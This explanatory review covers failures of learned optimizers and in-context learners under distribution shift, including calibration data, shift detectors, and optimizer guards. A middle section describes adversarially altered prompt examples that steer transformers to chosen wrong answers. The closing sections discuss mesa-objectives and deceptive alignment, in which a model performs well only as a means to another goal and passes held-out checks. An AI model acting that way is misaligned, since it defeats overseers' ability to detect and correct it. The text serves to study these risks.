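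Whether it is good to follow the examples depends on the user's purpose. *When Context Misleads* (2026) sets up a test in which the examples follow a fictional rule but the query asks for the real answer. With $N_R$ the number of real answers and $N_C$ the number that follow the fictional rule, the score is

$$\frac{N_R}{N_R + N_C}$$

A model that always follows its examples would handle reversed labels perfectly and score zero here. To be robust in both situations, a model has to infer how far the rule in its prompt is supposed to apply. Learned optimizers don't face this problem, because their gradients always come from the task the user wants solved.

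### Medical images and tables

With images, a shift can also lead to poorly chosen examples in the prompt. *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts* (Zhou et al., 2024) studied models that take both images and text, and included medical images from unfamiliar sources. A common method fills the prompt with the labelled images that look most similar to the query. It worked less well under shift because the separate network that judged similarity became unreliable, so part of the failure occurred before any in-context learning took place.

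The systems most like learned optimizers are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are networks trained on a very large number of synthetic prediction tasks. Given the labelled rows of a real table, for example patients with known outcomes, the model predicts the missing labels of other rows without changing its weights. As with VeLO, a program generates the training tasks, so the developers know exactly what they contain. Rezaee notes that the model gets its assumptions about data mainly from these tasks, not from an architecture designed for one type of data. The same kind of model also works on time-series forecasting after simple preparation of the inputs. This successful meta-generalization from synthetic tasks to real ones supports the view that broad training removes many failures.

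According to *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), tabular foundation models excel on small and medium tables whose rows all come from one distribution, but conventional models still beat them when the rows to predict come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. Such drift makes prediction harder for any method, as de Wynter's shifted queries did, so lower accuracy alone would not point to a fault in the learned procedure. Falling behind conventional models is more suggestive of one. If the synthetic training tasks always drew the labelled rows and the queries from the same distribution, nothing in training prepared the models for a difference between them, just as VeLO's meta-training never included a half-trained network.

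## Can failures be provoked, noticed and contained?

How much harm a failure does depends largely on whether anyone notices it in time. A learned optimizer's failures are usually easier to notice than a tabular foundation model's, because the optimizer's user is already recording the loss. A tabular foundation model returns a probability for every row, even rows where distribution shift has made it unreliable.

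### Visible and silent failures

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, show how a typical learned optimizer fails. They meta-trained the 2016 design on a small handwritten-digit classifier. On that task it beat gradient descent at first, but the loss began to rise after about 1,000 steps. On a convolutional network it diverged very quickly. Anyone watching the loss could have stopped either run and gone back to an earlier copy of the weights.

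A stall is harder to recognize. When Wichrowska and colleagues' optimizer stopped making progress on ImageNet, the flat loss could also have meant that the network had reached its limit. A comparison with other optimizers was needed to rule this out.

An in-context learner produces no loss for the query because it isn't given the answer, so a failure can go unnoticed. The Bayesian predictor that settled on $w = 3$ when the true weight was 4 is an extreme case. For a query of $x = 1$, its estimate of the expected squared error is 0.25, the variance of the noise, but the real figure is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. Comparing its predictions with the known answers in the examples would reveal the failure, since outputs for $x = 1$ average 4 and it predicts 3.

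### Is the model's confidence a warning?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, measured this expected calibration error for LLaMA models with different numbers of examples in the prompt. These are the results for the version with 30 billion weights:

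| | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 60.7% | 93.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Film reviews, calibration error | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| Commonsense questions, accuracy | 35.6% | 58.9% | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Commonsense questions, calibration error | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.283 | 0.289 |

The first example raised accuracy but worsened calibration on both tasks. This is fairly harmless on the film reviews, where the model was right 93% of the time. It could be overconfident by at most 0.07 on average, so most of its calibration error of 0.163 must come from underconfidence. The commonsense results are more worrying because Zhang and colleagues found many wrong answers with high confidence when the model wrote out an explanation before answering. The share of wrong answers given confidently grew with model size and the number of examples.

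Repetition also worsened the calibration of a smaller LLaMA model. Its calibration error was 0.064 when the prompt contained eight different film reviews. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a single review instead, the error rose to 0.111 or 0.219, depending on how they repeated it.

Zhang and colleagues could repair much of the miscalibration afterwards. The standard remedy, dividing the model's scores by a fitted constant, was not enough, but a method that also averages the corrected confidences within bins brought the error below 0.1. Such a correction needs labelled data from the task and may not hold after a shift. They drew the examples and the test questions from the same datasets, so their results don't show how calibration changes under shift. The models they tested are also several generations old.

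The evidence for tabular models is mixed. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which TabPFN stayed better calibrated than XGBoost, a popular conventional method, on data that drifted over time. But *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that TabPFN is well calibrated when two classes have equal numbers of labelled rows and increasingly favours the larger class as those numbers become unequal. This bias is regular enough that moving the decision threshold can correct it.

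A model's confidence can also be wrong because training did not produce the intended Bayesian predictor. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that a transformer trained to estimate its own uncertainty no longer matched Bayesian inference when the tasks shifted. According to *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), models from separate training runs can disagree about the same table, and methods that measure only the uncertainty that remains after seeing the labelled rows cannot detect this. Comparing several models would reveal the disagreement, but models with the same gap in their training may agree on a wrong answer.

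### An alarm for shifted tables

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) traces the silent failures of tabular models to their synthetic training tasks, which draw the labelled rows and the queries from the same process. The paper's alarm, CALD, needs no labels for the new rows but does need a spare set of labelled rows like the original ones, called the anchor.

CALD briefly trains the last part of the model to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting the model's earlier predictions on the new rows. These aims conflict when the new rows resemble the anchor, which keeps the loss on the anchor relatively high. If the new rows are very different, the model can contradict its earlier predictions on them without doing worse on the anchor, so an unusually low anchor loss is the warning sign.

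To decide what counts as unusually low, Nguyen and colleagues first run the procedure on $K$ batches of familiar rows. The alarm goes off when the anchor loss for a new batch falls below the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of these results. If the settings are fixed in advance and the batches are independent draws, then

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 99 familiar batches, the limit is 6%.

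Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two tabular models. It matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised relatively few alarms for harmless ones. However, they used known shifted data to help choose some of its settings, so the limit on false alarms does not apply to that comparison. They also proved that the anchor loss is lower under a severe enough shift, but none of the ten datasets they checked met the proof's condition. The mechanism behind the lower loss, less conflict between the two aims, did appear on nine of the ten.

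### Guards for learned optimizers

An optimizer's user can act on failures as well as detect them. A guard checks each step the learned optimizer proposes and, if the step fails the test, substitutes one from a known method. STAR's descent term, by contrast, is part of every update.

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, built a guard for convex problems, whose loss surfaces have no false minima. Let $T$ be one step of a known method, $x_k$ the current point and $y_k$ the learned optimizer's proposal. The rule is

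$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} y_k & \text{if } \lVert y_k - T(y_k)\rVert \le \alpha\mu_k \\ T(x_k) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ a constant below 1. The left side of the test is how far the known method would move if it started from the proposal. For gradient descent this distance is proportional to the gradient, so it is zero at a solution and usually large far away from one. The reference value $\mu_k$ comes from the same distance at earlier successful steps, for example as a moving average. Heaton and colleagues let it lag behind because some good learned optimizers get worse for a few steps before they get better.

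The distance from $x_k$ to the set of solutions provably goes to zero, provided that a solution exists and that $T$ and the problem meet some standard conditions. If the guard accepts infinitely many proposals, the test keeps getting stricter and forces $\lVert x_k - T(x_k)\rVert$ towards zero. If it accepts only finitely many, the algorithm eventually uses only the known method, which converges by itself.

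In one test, they trained the optimizer to recover signals with few nonzero entries from noisy measurements. About 10% of the entries were nonzero in the training signals and about 20% in the test signals, whose entries were also larger. The optimizer diverged without the guard and converged with it, and the guard activated at only three iterations. On another problem, the learned optimizer handled the shift and the guard never activated.

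Vítků and colleagues use a plainer test for neural networks. If $F$ is the loss, $y$ the learned optimizer's proposal and $z$ the one from gradient descent, their guard accepts $y$ only when

$$F(y) < F(z)$$

In practice, both methods take ten steps from the same starting point, and the guard compares their average losses on ten fresh batches of data. One step would be too few, because the learned optimizer typically raises the loss at first while it explores.

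Vítků and colleagues prove that the guarded optimizer converges to the minimum for smooth, strongly convex losses and suitable learning rates. Each step lowers the loss at least as much as a gradient descent step would. Neural network losses don't meet these conditions, and for non-convex losses they claim convergence only to a local minimum. In the experiments, when the learned optimizer diverged on convolutional networks, the guard used gradient descent from the start. On one set of spiral patterns, alternating between the two methods eventually worked much better than either alone.

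The guard made mistakes on a different dataset of points arranged in circles. After about 20,000 steps, the loss was so low that the noise in ten batches could hide the difference between the two proposals, so the guard accepted the diverging optimizer too often. Using more batches fixed this.

A loss guard might also work poorly with VeLO, which makes much of its progress near the end of a run. A comparison over ten steps would probably reject updates that would lower the loss later. The guard rails released with VeLO avoid this problem because they limit the number of steps without evaluating individual updates.

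Other designs act before an update, after it, or during the optimizer's training. *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026) screens the inputs to the learned part and keeps the classical step if they look unfamiliar, which can prevent a bad proposal from being made. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) undoes any update that worsens a chosen measurement by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Its guarantee allows the measurement to rise by $\varepsilon$ at every step, so a tolerance of 0.01 permits a total rise of 10 over 1,000 steps. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) needs no fallback. It trains the optimizer to meet a limit on its worst performance over a set of convex problems, and that limit covers every problem in the set, including those unlike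 the training examples.

### A guard for prompts

The same idea suggests a guard for in-context learning, though this is an extrapolation from the work on optimizers. Someone withholds a few of the prompt's examples and asks the model to predict their outputs. A program also fits a standard method $B$ to the remaining examples. With $E_M$ and $E_B$ the two errors on the withheld examples, the answer to the query is

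$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} M(x_{\text{query}}) & \text{if } E_M < E_B \\ B(x_{\text{query}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This would have worked well on the straight lines that Naim and colleagues tested. The transformer was slightly more accurate than kernel ridge regression when the coefficients came from the range it was trained on, but hundreds of times less accurate when that range was doubled. Even a few withheld points should therefore usually have triggered the switch.

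Language tasks are harder. The fallback has to be accurate enough to be worth using, but on film reviews Narnoli and Surdeanu's nearest-neighbour classifier was far less accurate than the language models. Prompts also contain few examples. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on ten withheld examples has a standard error of about 13 points, so the test can only detect large failures. Unlike an optimizer's guard, this guard can't correct a wrong choice at the next step.

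Withheld examples also come from the same source as the rest of the prompt, so they can reveal that the whole task is unfamiliar to the model but not that the query differs from the examples. CALD addresses this second problem.

Retraining is the other obvious remedy. It worked when Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on several input scales, because they knew in advance what would change. It worked less well in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version trained on synthetic data that changes over time. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and results on three datasets got measurably worse. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector is still needed after retraining, partly to detect harm from the retraining itself. For a single deployed model, Hill and colleagues' spectral signature of familiar prompts might serve as a detector, but using it requires access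 to the model's activations.

### Examples chosen to mislead

Random shifts may miss a model's worst failures, so some researchers search for them. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues altered examples in regression prompts to steer a transformer towards a wrong answer of their choice.

Altering a single example is provably enough to force any prediction from a linear attention layer. The layer adds up contributions from all the examples and can't discount an outlier, so one large contribution can outweigh the rest. This weakness comes with the otherwise sound method the layer has learned, and least squares has a similar one.

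Transformers with eight layers were vulnerable too. Altering the input of one example was generally enough for an attack to succeed, while attacks that altered only outputs generally needed several examples. Extra layers gave no consistent protection. Longer prompts helped when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when it grew in proportion to the prompt's length.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether an attack designed for one model worked on another. Attacks usually transferred between transformers with three or six layers, but often failed to transfer between larger ones, even when the models differed only in the random seed used in training. Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and least squares, in both directions. The failures between larger transformers suggest that models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar prompts may have learned different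 procedures, though Anwar and colleagues did not examine the procedures directly. A test of one trained model may therefore miss the weaknesses of another.

Adversarial training, which includes such altered prompts in the training data, helped considerably. Models trained against three altered examples also became much more robust to seven altered examples. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. When the attacks altered inputs, the training reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts very little. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* applies a similar defence to a transformer that learns from rewards, by training it alongside a population of attackers that corrupt those rewards.

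### Adversarial pretraining

An attacker may instead leave the examples alone and make small changes to the query. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, trained single linear attention layers on synthetic classification tasks, with and without such attacks. They then gave both layers clean examples of new tasks. Each entry shows accuracy on ordinary queries, then on attacked ones:

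| Task | Normal pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic task | 100% / 0% | 99% / 95% |
| Handwritten digits | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Pictures of clothing | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| Tiny colour photographs | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |

The normally trained layer relies on every feature that helps, including many only weakly related to the label, so a small change to each weak feature can reverse the answer. Adversarial pretraining makes the layer give more weight to the strong features of whatever task is in the prompt. If strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones, the theory suggests that the normal layer becomes vulnerable when weak features outnumber strong ones by about 20 to 1, and the adversarially trained one at about 400 to 1.

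The protection slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary queries, and Kumano and colleagues show that the robust layer can need many more examples to match the normal one. If the attacks in training are too strong, the best solution for a single layer is to output zero for every query.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extends the theory to several layers. The examples there belong to two classes whose features average $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with covariance $\Sigma$. Up to a rotation that differs between tasks, the best weights for ordinary queries are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For attacked queries, they are

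$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $\tau$ grows with the size of the attack. Suppose that one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are (1, 10), which give an average query a score of 2. A change of length 0.35 to the query can move that score by 3.5, enough to reverse the answer. With $\tau = 0.5$ the weights become about (0.67, 0.20). The average score is then 0.69, and the same change moves it by only 0.24.

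Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer with adversarial pretraining approaches the best possible accuracy on attacked queries as the number of examples grows. Normal pretraining cannot achieve this even with unlimited tasks and examples, so adding more tasks does not replace training on attacks. The new tasks are only rotations drawn from the training distribution, so the proof does not cover a new input scale or a new kind of function.

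### Failing at a task or pursuing another one

Hubinger and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which a model competently does the wrong thing. They call the criterion used in training the "base objective" and the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search the "mesa-objective". The two may agree on every training task and still differ.

One example is an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects. An agent that had lost its ability to navigate would wander instead. The skilful agent may be more dangerous, since greater ability makes it better at reaching the wrong target.

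Learned optimizers provide little evidence about this danger. When VeLO failed, it failed to lower the loss it was given, and none of its developers' tests showed it skilfully lowering a different loss instead. This is roughly as expected, because its gradients come from the user's loss and change immediately when that loss changes. By contrast, according to Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer's output no longer depends directly on the base objective once training has ended. The absence of goal failures in learned optimizers is therefore only weak reassurance about systems that might have their own objectives.

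A learned optimizer could still have tendencies that don't come from the loss, because it takes the weights and the step count as inputs along with the gradients. One could test for them by clearing its running averages, supplying gradients of zero, and checking whether the weights still move in a consistent direction. Even a strong tendency of this kind would not be a mesa-objective in the strict sense, which requires an internal search.

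In-context learning is closer to the maze example, because a prompt often leaves the task ambiguous. A model that is shown Tokyo for Japan and Paris for France, then answers "Sydney" for Australia, may be competently naming each country's largest city instead of its capital. Scoring the answers by both rules helps to distinguish a wrong choice of task from a lack of ability. A high score on the unintended rule suggests that the model chose the wrong task, and low scores on both suggest that it can't do either. By this standard, the regression transformers whose predictions levelled off at fixed values lacked competence. But choosing the wrong task in one prompt is not evidence of a lasting objective either, since one more example might correct it.

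Withheld examples can reveal a wrong choice of task only if the two rules give different answers on them. They would not expose what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a model does well on the base objective only as a means to another end. Such a model would pass the check and continue to determine the answer. Settling whether a model has an objective of its own would therefore require evidence from inside the model.
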